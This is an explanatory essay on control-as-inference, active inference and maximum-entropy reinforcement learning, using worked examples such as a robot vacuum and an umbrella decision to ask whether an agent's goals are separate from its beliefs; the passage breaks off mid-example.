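# Control-as-inference and active inference: are an agent's goals separate from its beliefs?

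## What does it mean for an agent's goals to be separate from its beliefs?

An agent is anything that takes in observations and selects actions, such as a person, a rat or a chess program. Control-as-inference and active inference are two theories of how an agent plans, and both treat planning as calculating probabilities. In control-as-inference, which belongs to machine learning, an agent assumes that it has already succeeded and infers which actions would explain its success. Active inference belongs to neuroscience, where Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it as a theory of the brain. It holds that an agent perceives and acts so as to make its observations match what it expects, given its model of the world.

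Most older theories of choice give an agent two kinds of state, beliefs about how things are and goals for how things should be. Control-as-inference and active inference express both as probabilities, which raises the question of whether the division is a fact about agents or only about how people usually model them.

### Probability and utility

The older picture has its standard form in expected utility theory. A belief is a probability. A goal is a utility, a number that measures how strongly the agent prefers an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, with each outcome's probability as its weight:

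$$EU(A)=\sum_{o}P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome. The agent should pick the act with the highest total. (Economists also use the theory to predict what people in fact choose, and there it often fails.)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, staying dry without one is worth 10, and getting wet is worth 0.

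| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 |

The walker should take the umbrella. Changing either the belief or the goal can reverse this advice. If the belief changes and the chance of rain drops to 0.4, leaving the umbrella at home is worth 6, which is more than the 5 for taking it. If the goal changes instead, the chance of rain stays at 0.6, but getting wet might now be worth 2, walking with the umbrella 4, and a dry walk without it 8. Taking the umbrella is then worth 4, and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4.

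Both sets of utilities rank the three outcomes in the same order, so the advice must also depend on their relative spacing. The encumbered walk lies halfway between the worst outcome and the best in the first set, but a third of the way up in the second. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, preserves this relative spacing and so never changes the advice.

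Philosophers have a version of this picture without the numbers. *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Holton 2009) traces it back at least to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that a belief alone will not move anyone to act. Believing there is water in the fridge sends a thirsty person to the kitchen but doesn't move someone who isn't thirsty. *Précis of Humean Nature* (Sinhababu 2018) starts from Hume's phrase that reason is "the slave of the passions". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Many philosophers add that beliefs and desires differ in direction of fit: a belief should be changed to match the world, whereas a desire calls for changing the world to match it. The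 picture has always had opponents. Holton points out that Kant thought the bare judgement that an action is right could be enough to motivate it.

### Decision processes

Expected utility theory in this simple form covers a single choice. For long sequences of choices, engineers and computer scientists use a richer vocabulary, which Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, lays out. Take a robot vacuum cleaner. Its *states* are the situations it can be in, such as "in the hall with half a battery". Its *actions* are the things it can do, such as driving to the kitchen. The *dynamics*, $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, give the probability of each next state after an action: perhaps the drive to the kitchen succeeds nine times in ten. The *reward*, $r(s_t,a_t)$, is a number for each state and action, say +1 for cleaning a room and −5 for running flat. A *policy*,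 $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and a very plain one is "below a fifth of a battery, always return to the dock". The standard task of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}E[\,r(s_t,a_t)\,].$$

A problem of this kind is a *Markov decision process* if the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the robot got to the hall doesn't matter. In the *partially observed* form, the agent cannot see its state. A robot with only a bump sensor has to work out from the bumps which room it is in, and it plans using a probability for each room. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum point out in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024) that the standard active inference models that plan ahead take this form.

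Beliefs and goals have different symbols here, $p$ and $r$. Levine describes the conventional view, in which a modeller adds the reward to a probabilistic model from outside, and finding a good policy is a different type of problem from inference. His tutorial works out the alternative, in which the modeller includes success as a yes/no variable in the model, and planning becomes an inference in that model.

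### Inference

Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, explain inference through a farmer who wants to know the quality of the soil and can see only the crop. Suppose the farmer starts by giving good soil a probability of 0.3. This is the *prior*. Good soil produces a heavy crop with probability 0.8 and poor soil with probability 0.2. These are the *likelihoods*. The crop comes in heavy, and Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*, the probability of good soil in the light of the harvest:

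$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx0.63$$

The farmer's whole probability distribution over soils, crops and the effects of fertiliser is a *generative model*, so called because one could use it to generate imaginary harvests.

Two measurements on distributions come up constantly. *Entropy*, $H(p)=-\sum_z p(z)\ln p(z)$, measures how uncertain a distribution leaves one about the result. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms), and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33. The *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

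$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{z}p(z)\ln\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

With the biased coin as $p$ and the fair coin as $q$, this comes to 0.37 nats. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Swapping the coins gives 0.51 nats, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense, which would be the same in both directions.

Exact posteriors often take too much computation. A farmer with twenty fields, each good or poor, has over a million combinations to weigh if the soil of one field is a clue to the soil of the next. *Variational inference* is one of several ways to avoid this. It uses a simple family of distributions and finds the member $q$ that minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$, its divergence from the hard distribution $p$. The farmer might use twenty separate probabilities, one per field, which makes the computation manageable but ignores the correlation between neighbouring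 fields. Levine fits policies in the same way, except that the hard distribution ranges over whole sequences of states and actions.

### Belief in place of value

The strongest statement of the view that goals are beliefs is in the main textbook of active inference, *Active Inference* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022). The book starts from the usual approach in control theory, reinforcement learning and economics, which assigns each state a value and has the agent seek valuable states. In active inference, according to the book, the agent has an implicit prior belief that it will realise its preferences, and its preference for a course of action becomes a belief about what it will do and encounter. This "replaces the notion of value" with the notion of prior belief (quoted in Junker and colleagues).

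Parr, Pezzulo and Friston admit that treating preferences as prior beliefs looks strange to anyone trained in reinforcement learning, but they give several reasons for it. An agent with a prior preference will act to fulfil it, because no other course is consistent with what it believes about its own future. Probabilities also express degrees of uncertainty, which they think a value function does not do directly. They like the link to physics, where a particle follows the path that minimises a certain quantity. Finally, they note that an experimenter can measure a course of action directly but has to infer a value function. This last point gives beliefs no advantage over values, since by their own account the experimenter has to infer prior beliefs too.

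Junker and colleagues urge caution about the word "belief", which in this literature means a probability distribution over a set of states. The definition doesn't require the distribution to change when it turns out to be wrong, as ordinary beliefs do. So "goals are beliefs" could mean merely that goals can be written as probability distributions. The claim that would matter to a psychologist or a philosopher is much stronger: that the separation of goals from beliefs is a convention of the modeller and not a fact about agents. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what "separation" means.

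### Three senses of "separate"

A model has *formal separation* if goals and beliefs appear in it as different terms. Expected utility theory has it, with $U$ for goals and $P$ for beliefs, and so does a Markov decision process. Formal separation is a property of the model, and the agent being modelled may or may not share it. Gottwald and Braun distinguish process interpretations, in which the steps of the calculation represent the agent's actual reasoning, from "as if" interpretations, in which the calculation is a tool for deriving the agent's behaviour. Under an "as if" interpretation, we can't infer from the two terms whether the agent itself has separate parts for goals and beliefs.

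An agent has *functional separation* if it stores its goals and beliefs separately and can change either without changing the other. Junker and colleagues describe an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere, yet it still prefers red. They conclude that it has both beliefs and desires, even though its preferences also take the form of a probability distribution. The philosopher David Lewis, whom they quote, held that "Any values can go with any credences", where a credence is a degree of belief. He also argued against the idea that desiring something is just believing it to be good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he showed that this idea leads to inconsistency in a familiar form of decision theory, because rational agents revise beliefs and desires differently. Several philosophers have since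 defended reworded versions of the idea.

*Behavioural identifiability* holds if an observer who sees only what the agent does can work out its goals and beliefs separately.

An agent's goals and beliefs can be separate in one of these three senses but not in another. Ines thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 and assigns utilities of 2 to getting wet, 4 to carrying an umbrella and 8 to staying dry without one. Tom thinks the chance is 0.4 and assigns utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Both leave their umbrellas at home, because the expected utility of doing so is 4.4 against 4 for Ines and 6 against 5 for Tom. Each has functional separation, since a new forecast would change their probability of rain but not their utilities. But a neighbour who sees them set off cannot tell from their behaviour that Ines expects rain and does not much mind getting wet, while Tom minds and does not expect rain.

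Watching for longer would help the neighbour in some cases but not in others. Reinforcement learning problems often include a discount, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 10 one step ahead counts as 9. Levine notes that changing the dynamics can have the same effect, if every action is given a one-in-ten chance of ending in a state from which there is no return. If that state gives no reward, the reward of 10 again counts as 9. An agent that discounts later rewards and an agent that believes every action carries this risk will therefore follow the same policy in every state, although the discount seems to belong to the agent's goals and the risk to its beliefs. Even a complete list of an agent's preferences may not determine its beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Jeffrey's version of expected utility theory allows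 probability and utility to be rescaled together, so two pairs of probability and utility functions with different probabilities can represent the same preferences.

An agent's goals and beliefs can be functionally separate even when a model of the agent doesn't separate them formally. A psychologist might model Ines with a score of 4.4 for leaving the umbrella and 4 for taking it, without writing down a probability or a utility. Ines still has both, so the scores will be wrong once a new forecast changes her probability of rain.

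Ruth is the reverse case. A friend used a 0.6 probability of rain and utilities of 0, 5 and 10 to work out an answer to every bet or gamble Ruth could be offered that day. The friend wrote the answers on a card, and Ruth follows it. A stranger could recover the friend's numbers from her behaviour. She will pay up to 60 pence for a ticket that pays a pound if it rains, which points to a probability of 0.6. She will give up the encumbered walk for a gamble between a soaking and a free walk only when the odds of the free walk are better than even, which puts the encumbered walk's utility halfway between the other two. So the friend's calculation has formal separation, and Ruth's behaviour is identifiable. But the card lists only answers. If Ruth hears that the storm has passed, the card has no probability for her to lower, and her friend will have to write a new card.

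## How can planning be turned into a calculation of probabilities?

Control-as-inference starts from an ordinary Markov decision process, with its states, actions, dynamics and reward, and adds one yes/no variable for each time step. Levine calls it the *optimality variable* and writes it $O_t$, where $O_t=1$ means that step $t$ was optimal. The reward sets its probability:

$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp\big(r(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

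A reward of 0 makes success certain, a reward of −1 gives it a probability of 0.368, and a reward of −2 gives it a probability of 0.135. Nobody observes the success variable $O_t$. To plan, the agent supposes that $O_t=1$ at every step and uses Bayes' rule to work out which actions would explain it, much as the farmer worked out the quality of the soil from the harvest.

Take the robot vacuum cleaner again, in the kitchen with time for one more job. Sweeping the open floor has a reward of −1 and sweeping under the table has a reward of −2. (The rewards are negative because they count the battery each job uses up.) Before the agent supposes anything about success, the two jobs are equally probable. Afterwards, the probability of sweeping the open floor is

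$$\frac{0.368\times0.5}{0.368\times0.5+0.135\times0.5}\approx0.73$$

and the probability of sweeping under the table is 0.27. These two numbers are the vacuum's policy in the kitchen. An agent that maximised expected utility would sweep the open floor every time.

### From single actions to whole plans

A *trajectory*, $\tau$, is a complete sequence of states and actions. If the agent supposes success at every step from 1 to $T$, Bayes' rule gives each trajectory a posterior probability of

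$$p(\tau\mid O_{1:T}=1)\;\propto\;\Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The bracket is the probability that the world would produce those states in response to those actions. The exponential, which Levine admits may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first, is used because of the last factor. The probabilities of success at each step are multiplied together, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product depends on the total reward.

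In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the bracket is 1 for any trajectory that can happen from the starting state and 0 for any that can't. The posterior of a possible trajectory is then simply proportional to the exponential of its total reward. (Where chance affects the result, supposing success also distorts the agent's beliefs about its luck, and it takes too many risks.)

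The vacuum is now back in the hall, with time for two actions. It can drive to the kitchen or the bedroom, and either drive has a reward of −1. In the kitchen it can do the same two jobs as before. In the bedroom it can clean clockwise or anticlockwise, and each has a reward of −1.2.

| Plan | Total reward | Exponential | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, open floor | −2.0 | 0.135 | 0.33 |
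| Kitchen, under the table | −3.0 | 0.050 | 0.12 |
| Bedroom, clockwise | −2.2 | 0.111 | 0.27 |
| Bedroom, anticlockwise | −2.2 | 0.111 | 0.27 |

The exponentials add up to 0.407, and dividing each by that sum gives the posterior. Sweeping the open floor of the kitchen is the most probable plan and also has the highest reward, so an agent that looks for the most probable trajectory is doing ordinary planning. But the first move is more likely to be to the bedroom (0.545 against 0.455), because two decent plans begin there.

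### Backward messages

Listing every plan soon becomes impossible. With two actions per step, ten steps give 1,024 plans and thirty give over a billion. Levine avoids the list with a standard method of inference that runs from the last step to the first. It uses *backward messages*, which are probabilities of success from now on:

$$\beta_t(s_t,a_t)=p(O_{t:T}=1\mid s_t,a_t),\qquad \beta_t(s_t)=p(O_{t:T}=1\mid s_t)$$

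The message for a state and an action is the probability that every step from $t$ to the end is optimal if the agent takes that action in that state at step $t$. The message for a state alone is the average of these probabilities over actions, weighted by each action's prior probability.

For the vacuum, the last step comes straight from the rewards. The kitchen's message is the average of 0.368 and 0.135, or 0.252, and the bedroom's is 0.301. One step earlier, driving to the kitchen has a message of 0.368 × 0.252 = 0.093, the probability that the drive is optimal times the probability that what follows is. Driving to the bedroom has 0.368 × 0.301 = 0.111. Bayes' rule then gives the policy,

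$$p(a_t\mid s_t,O_{t:T}=1)=\frac{\beta_t(s_t,a_t)\,p(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta_t(s_t)}$$

and the result for the kitchen is 0.455 once more, without any list of plans. The agent can ignore earlier steps, because the process is Markov.

Logarithms bring the messages closer to the usual form of reinforcement learning. Define $Q(s_t,a_t)=\log\beta_t(s_t,a_t)$ and $V(s_t)=\log\beta_t(s_t)$. In a deterministic world,

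$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1}),\qquad V(s_t)=\log\sum_{a}\exp Q(s_t,a)$$

(The formula for $V$ leaves out the prior probability of the actions. If every state offers the same number of equally probable actions, this shifts $V$ by the same amount for every state at a given step, so it doesn't affect the policy.)

These are the *soft Bellman equations*. The ordinary Bellman equation, which most of reinforcement learning is based on, has the same first half, but its $V(s_t)$ is the highest of the $Q$ values. The soft value is close to that maximum when one action is far better than the rest, and noticeably higher when several are about equally good. The best job in the kitchen is worth −1 and the best in the bedroom −1.2, but the rooms' soft values are −0.69 and −0.51. The bedroom's is higher because it has two equally good jobs, which adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to the −1.2.

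The policy in this notation is $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)=\exp(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t))$. An older rule of thumb, *Boltzmann exploration*, also chooses actions in proportion to $\exp(Q)$ but computes $Q$ with the ordinary maximum. Ordinary $Q$ values for the vacuum's first move are −2 for the kitchen and −2.2 for the bedroom, so Boltzmann exploration would send it to the kitchen with probability 0.55. Under the soft equations, the probability is 0.455, because they also take into account the choices the vacuum will have when it arrives.

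### Reward plus entropy

The soft policy doesn't maximise expected reward. Always sweeping the kitchen's open floor earns −2, while the soft policy earns −2.23 on average. To find what it does maximise, let $q(\tau)$ be the probability of each trajectory under some policy $\pi$, and let $Z$ be the sum of the exponentials (0.407 in the table). The KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior over trajectories is

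$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=E_q\Big[\log q(\tau)-\sum_{t}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\log Z$$

In a deterministic world $q(\tau)$ is just the product of the policy's action probabilities. The average of $-\log q(\tau)$ is therefore the sum of the policy's entropies at the states it visits, and rearranging gives

$$E_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+H\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]=\log Z-D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The left side is expected reward plus expected entropy. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the left side can't exceed $\log Z$, and it equals $\log Z$ only when the policy matches the posterior. For the vacuum, $\log Z$ is −0.90. The soft policy has an average reward of −2.23 and an entropy of 1.33, which add up to −0.90. Always sweeping the open floor earns a higher reward, −2, but has no entropy, so its total is −2.

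Reinforcement learning with this objective is called *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*. Many other algorithms include an entropy bonus just to stop the policy from settling too early on one action. Levine points out that this is usually a different objective, because such a bonus only keeps the policy random in the states it visits. A maximum-entropy agent also steers towards states where it can act randomly without losing much reward, which is why the vacuum went to the bedroom.

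### Temperature

A *temperature*, $\alpha$, sets the weight on entropy. The probability of success becomes $\exp(r/\alpha)$, and the objective becomes reward plus $\alpha$ times entropy. For the two kitchen jobs, with rewards of −1 and −2, the policy changes with $\alpha$ as follows.

| Temperature | Open floor | Under the table |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
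| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

As the temperature falls towards zero, the agent gets closer to choosing the best action every time, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning. In the two-room problem, the vacuum starts to favour the kitchen once the temperature drops below about 0.3.

Dividing the temperature by ten has the same effect on the policy as multiplying every reward by ten. In expected utility theory, by contrast, multiplying all the utilities by a positive number never changes which option is best. Here the size of the rewards also affects how consistently the agent chooses the better option. Adding the same number to every reward still makes no difference, as long as all plans have the same number of steps.

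### The reward is still an input

If a reward is positive, $\exp(r)$ is greater than 1 and can't be a probability. A reward of +1, for example, gives 2.72. Levine doesn't regard this as much of a restriction, because one can subtract the highest possible reward from every reward. If the vacuum gets +1 for cleaning a room and −5 for running flat, those become 0 and −6. The probabilities of success are then 1 and 0.0025, and the policy doesn't change.

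This trick also shows that the probability of success means little by itself. Subtracting a further 5 from every reward would make "success" about 150 times less probable at each step without changing anything the vacuum does. Only ratios between these probabilities matter, whereas we can compare a probability of rain with how often it rains.

Levine then shows that the optimality variable is unnecessary. A modeller can delete it and multiply each trajectory's weight by $\exp(r(s_t,a_t))$ for each step. This factor doesn't have to be a probability, so rewards can now be positive. The later calculations don't change, and Levine describes the choice between the two versions as a matter of notation.

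Somebody still has to supply the rewards, so the derivation doesn't produce a goal out of beliefs. The rewards and the dynamics enter the posterior through different factors, so the model still has formal separation in the previous section's sense, although both factors now go into the same calculation. Levine hopes that reading a reward as the log probability of an event might one day make rewards easier to design, but he leaves that to future work.

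Using the exponential is also a choice. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, show that two widely used planning methods differ only in how they define the probability of success. Model predictive path integral control uses the exponential of the total reward. The cross-entropy method gives a plan a probability of 1 if its total reward is above some threshold and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of −2.1, only the open-floor plan in the vacuum's table would count as a success, and it would get all the probability. With a threshold of −2.5, three plans would count, and each would get a third. The rewards and the dynamics don't determine which definition of success is right.

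The distinction between goals and beliefs is less clear for the prior over actions. So far, all actions have had the same prior probability. Suppose instead that the two kitchen jobs have the same reward, but that the vacuum's prior probability of sweeping the open floor is 0.73. Its policy will again be to sweep the open floor with probability 0.73 and do the other job with probability 0.27. Levine notes that one can always move a prior over actions into the reward by adding its logarithm. A habit of sweeping the open floor and a preference for sweeping it therefore lead to the same policy, which makes it harder to infer the reward from behaviour.

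### KL control and the earlier versions

Levine traces this view back to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1960 described how an algorithm for estimating the state of a system from noisy measurements could also solve control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. For these problems, though not in general, the average action of the maximum-entropy policy is exactly the best action.

Attias (2003) planned with a method much like the one used to fit hidden Markov models, which are models of a sequence of unseen states. Todorov, whose work from 2006 to 2008 includes an account of Kalman's result, found a class of decision problems that become linear when the agent chooses its next state directly and the calculation uses exponentials of the values instead of the values. The calculation then needs only additions and multiplications, as it did for the vacuum's backward messages, and never takes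 a maximum. Toussaint (2009) adapted an approximate message-passing algorithm to planning. Ziebart and his colleagues used the model in the other direction in 2008, to infer rewards from people's behaviour, and his 2010 thesis gives the version without optimality variables.

Kappen and his colleagues developed a form now usually called *KL control*. The agent has some default behaviour, $p_0$, and pays for departing from it. Its score is its expected reward minus the KL divergence between what it does and what it would have done by default:

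$$E_q\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\tau)\,\|\,p_0(\tau)\big)$$

The best $q(\tau)$ is proportional to the default multiplied by the exponential of the total reward, $p_0(\tau)\exp(\sum_t r)$. If the default is to choose uniformly among the actions, the penalty at each step is the logarithm of the number of actions minus the policy's entropy. For the coins in the previous section, for example, the KL divergence of the biased coin from the fair one equals the fair coin's entropy minus the biased coin's. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is therefore KL control with a uniform default. The same penalty is used with other defaults to fine-tune language models.

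### Soft actor-critic

A table of messages works for a vacuum with three rooms, but a robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds has far too many states to list in a table. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced the best-known practical algorithm from this line of work, for tasks with continuous actions, in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). Soft actor-critic trains neural networks to serve as a *critic*, which estimates the soft $Q$ value of each action, and an *actor*, which is the policy.

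The algorithm alternates between updating the critic and updating the actor. It adjusts the critic until its estimates fit the soft Bellman equation for the current policy, then moves the actor closer, in KL divergence, to the distribution proportional to $\exp(Q)$. The match is rarely perfect, because that distribution can have any shape and the actor is usually a simple one like a bell curve. Haarnoja and colleagues proved that when the number of actions is finite and both steps are exact, each round gives a policy at least as good as the last, and the process converges on the best policy the actor can represent. The proof doesn't cover the neural-network version, which only approximates these steps.

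Soft actor-critic can also learn from old experience, including actions that earlier versions of its policy took. Many competing methods needed fresh data for nearly every update, which is hard to collect on a real robot. Its inventors reported that it beat earlier methods on a range of standard simulated tasks and, unlike many methods of the time, gave similar results from one training run to the next.

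In a follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) explained that a badly chosen temperature could drastically worsen performance, and that the right temperature depends on the size of the rewards. They instead chose a target for the average entropy and let the algorithm adjust the temperature until the policy met it. They reported that this largely removed the need to tune each task by hand, and they tested the algorithm on a walking four-legged robot and on a robotic hand that worked from camera images.

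Randomness is useful for more than exploration. Levine describes a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for running fast in any direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning would produce a robot that runs in one arbitrary direction. The maximum-entropy policy runs in every direction with equal probability, which makes it a better starting point for learning to run in a particular direction.

### Maximum-entropy methods in 2025 and 2026

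In 2020 Millidge and colleagues wrote that algorithms derived from control-as-inference often outperformed their non-random counterparts, but by 2025 opinion was more mixed. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, acknowledge soft actor-critic's strong record on standard benchmarks but observe that most recent work on learning to control robots uses other methods. A common choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps and doesn't have to include entropy in its objective. Practitioners usually explain their choice by the computation required, sensitivity to settings and ease of customisation. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft actor-critic's maximum-entropy objective is also a problem.

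They illustrate this with a small deterministic problem in which an action is any number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes the agent to a "good" state, where an action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns +1 and any other action earns −20. Zero or a positive number takes it to a "bad" state, where every action earns −1. The best plan is obviously to go to the good state and then act precisely. But precision has a cost in entropy. At a temperature of 1, the soft value of the good state is

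$$\ln\big(0.2\,e^{1}+1.8\,e^{-20}\big)\approx-0.61$$

where 0.2 and 1.8 are the widths of the successful and unsuccessful ranges of action. The soft value of the bad state is $\ln(2e^{-1})\approx-0.31$. The bad state wins because any action will do there, just as the bedroom beat the kitchen. An agent that followed the soft equations exactly would go there about 57 per cent of the time. Soft actor-critic did worse, since its actor has a single peak and placed that peak in the middle of the wrong half, so almost every attempt ended with −1. PPO learned to go to the good state.

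More exploration would not have helped, because the wrong answer is the correct solution to the maximum-entropy problem. Zhang and colleagues also prove that adding states to any decision process with continuous actions can make the maximum-entropy policy at a chosen state any policy at all, even the worst possible, without changing the ordinary best policy. The proof doesn't show how often this problem occurs in real tasks.

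PPO and soft actor-critic were compared on six simulated tasks, with five training runs each. PPO did better at steering a vehicle at high speed, flying a four-rotor drone and controlling a four-legged robot. Soft actor-critic did better at balancing a two-link arm, getting round a wall and making a one-legged robot hop. It learned to fly the drone in a simplified simulation, and failed only when it had to control all four rotors. When only a few precise actions would have kept the vehicle on its path, soft actor-critic's soft $Q$ values favoured an action that took the vehicle further off. PPO got stuck at the wall because driving straight towards the goal brought an immediate reward, and its policy narrowed before it had found the way round.

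Six tasks are too few to show which algorithm is better in general, but the results fit the explanation that entropy helps where the agent can recover from an imprecise action and hurts where it can't. Zhang and colleagues found more direct support by training one critic with the entropy term and another without it, and having the actor follow the second wherever the two disagreed strongly. This change mostly corrected the failures with the vehicle and the drone. Adjusting a single temperature for the whole task, as in the 2018 follow-up, helped in some of the difficult tasks but still didn't beat PPO. Zhang and colleagues don't offer their modification as a practical algorithm, because comparing the two critics across all possible actions becomes impractical when there are many actions.

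Planning by inference doesn't depend on soft actor-critic, and researchers still use it. Adamiat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, applied it to a standard test problem about a car in a valley. The car's engine is too weak to drive straight up to its goal, so it must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain speed. Their controller plans several steps ahead by passing messages, and simulated spiking neurons do the calculation for the car's dynamics. It solves the problem with a model that contains, instead of a reward function, a probability distribution over the positions and speeds that the designers want the car to reach.

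## What goes wrong when beliefs are conditioned on success?

Every action in the vacuum's world has exactly one possible result, so supposing success can only change the vacuum's beliefs about its own actions. When chance also affects results, success may be partly due to luck, and Bayes' rule attributes it to both luck and the choice of action. An agent that plans by supposing success therefore changes its beliefs about how the world behaves as well as its choice of action.

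### A gamble

Suppose an agent has two actions to choose from, with a uniform prior over them. The safe action gives a reward of −1. The risky action gives 0 or −10 with equal chance, which averages −5, so an agent that maximised expected reward would never take it. The probabilities of success are

$$p(O=1\mid\text{safe})=e^{-1}\approx0.367879,\qquad p(O=1\mid\text{risky})=0.5\,e^{0}+0.5\,e^{-10}\approx0.500023$$

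and the posterior probability of the risky action is

$$\frac{0.500023}{0.500023+0.367879}\approx0.58$$

Conditioning on success also changes the agent's belief about its luck. If it gambles, its probability of winning, given success, is 0.5/0.500023, or 99.995 per cent by Bayes' rule, although the true probability is still 50 per cent.

Suppose 100,000 agents choose at random between playing safe and gambling. Of the 50,000 who play safe, about 18,394 succeed. Of the 50,000 who gamble, all 25,000 winners succeed, as does about one of the losers. Gamblers therefore make up 58 per cent of the successful agents, and nearly all of those gamblers won. This correctly describes successful agents, but it is bad advice for an agent who has yet to choose, because it leaves out the 25,000 or so who gambled and failed.

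The agent also overestimates how well its plan will do. Under its posterior beliefs, it expects an average reward of −0.42, but it will actually average −3.3, which is worse than the −1 it would get by always playing safe. If the possible loss is −1,000 instead of −10, the agent still gambles with probability 0.58, because a lost gamble's probability of success was already close to zero at −10.

Lowering the temperature does not help either, although it would in a deterministic world. At a temperature of 0.1, the agent gambles more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

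### The two backups

A *backup* is a formula for calculating an action's value from the values of the states it may lead to. Levine gives one backup from exact inference and another from his repair, which holds the dynamics fixed. To apply them to the gamble, we can treat winning and losing as states with values of 0 and −10.

| | Exact inference | Dynamics held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an action | $r+\log E[\exp V(s_{t+1})]$ | $r+E[V(s_{t+1})]$ |
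| Safe | −1 | −1 |
| Risky | −0.69 | −5 |
| Probability of gambling | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Reward the agent expects | −0.42 | −1.07 |
| Reward it gets on average | −3.3 | −1.07 |

If an action has only one possible result, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and the two formulas agree. Otherwise the first formula gives most of the weight to the best result. An agent using exact inference therefore prefers the gamble whenever the chance of winning is above 0.37, while an agent maximizing average reward would prefer it only above 0.9.

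Levine explains the first formula as the value of an action to an agent that can influence the dynamics as well as its own actions, but pays a penalty for moving them away from the truth. The penalty is a KL divergence:

$$\log E_p[\exp V]=\max_q\Big\{E_q[V]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

Here $p$ is the true distribution over results and $q$ is the one the agent plans with. If the agent plans with the true odds, there is no penalty and the gamble is worth −5. If it is certain of winning, its expected loss falls to zero and the penalty is only $\ln 2$, so the gamble is worth −0.69. The agent therefore does better on this objective by believing it will win, because the penalty for that belief is much smaller than the expected loss it removes.

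### The repair

Levine's repair is to forbid this. The agent may choose its policy, but its distribution over trajectories must use the true starting probabilities and the true dynamics:

$$q(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

The dynamics terms cancel in this distribution's KL divergence from the posterior, which leaves the same maximum-entropy objective as in a deterministic world.

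Levine concedes that this is "a bit unsatisfying" as a departure from ordinary inference, but shows that it is a form of variational inference. Modellers usually restrict the distribution to save computation, as with the farmer's twenty fields. For the gamble, however, the exact posterior takes one line of arithmetic, and the restriction is there to keep the agent from using it. The repaired agent's distribution is 0.84 nats from the posterior, and relaxing the restriction to improve the approximation would make the agent gamble again.

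Control as inference works once some of the agent's beliefs are protected from its goal. Bayes' rule treats the action and the result of a gamble alike, as unknowns that might explain success, so the modeler has to specify that the agent controls only the action. This suggests that an agent that plans well this way in a world with chance needs to keep some beliefs functionally separate from its goals, namely estimates of the odds that don't change when it supposes success. This is weaker evidence about agents in general, because the protection makes no difference in a deterministic world, and an agent without it in a world with chance would still be an agent, though a reckless one. The protection also covers only beliefs about the world. The policy is still a probability distribution that mixes what the agent wants with what it knows.

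### Which kind of inference is planning?

Researchers on planning as inference have often been vague about exactly what they want to infer, and Levine's repair is one way to specify it. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) found that "planning as inference" had been used for at least three different kinds of inference. They argue that planning is a distinct kind of inference from all of these.

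A small example shows the differences. An agent must go through one of two doors, each equally likely to be the unlocked one. A lamp will show which door is unlocked, but the agent must make its plan before the lamp comes on.

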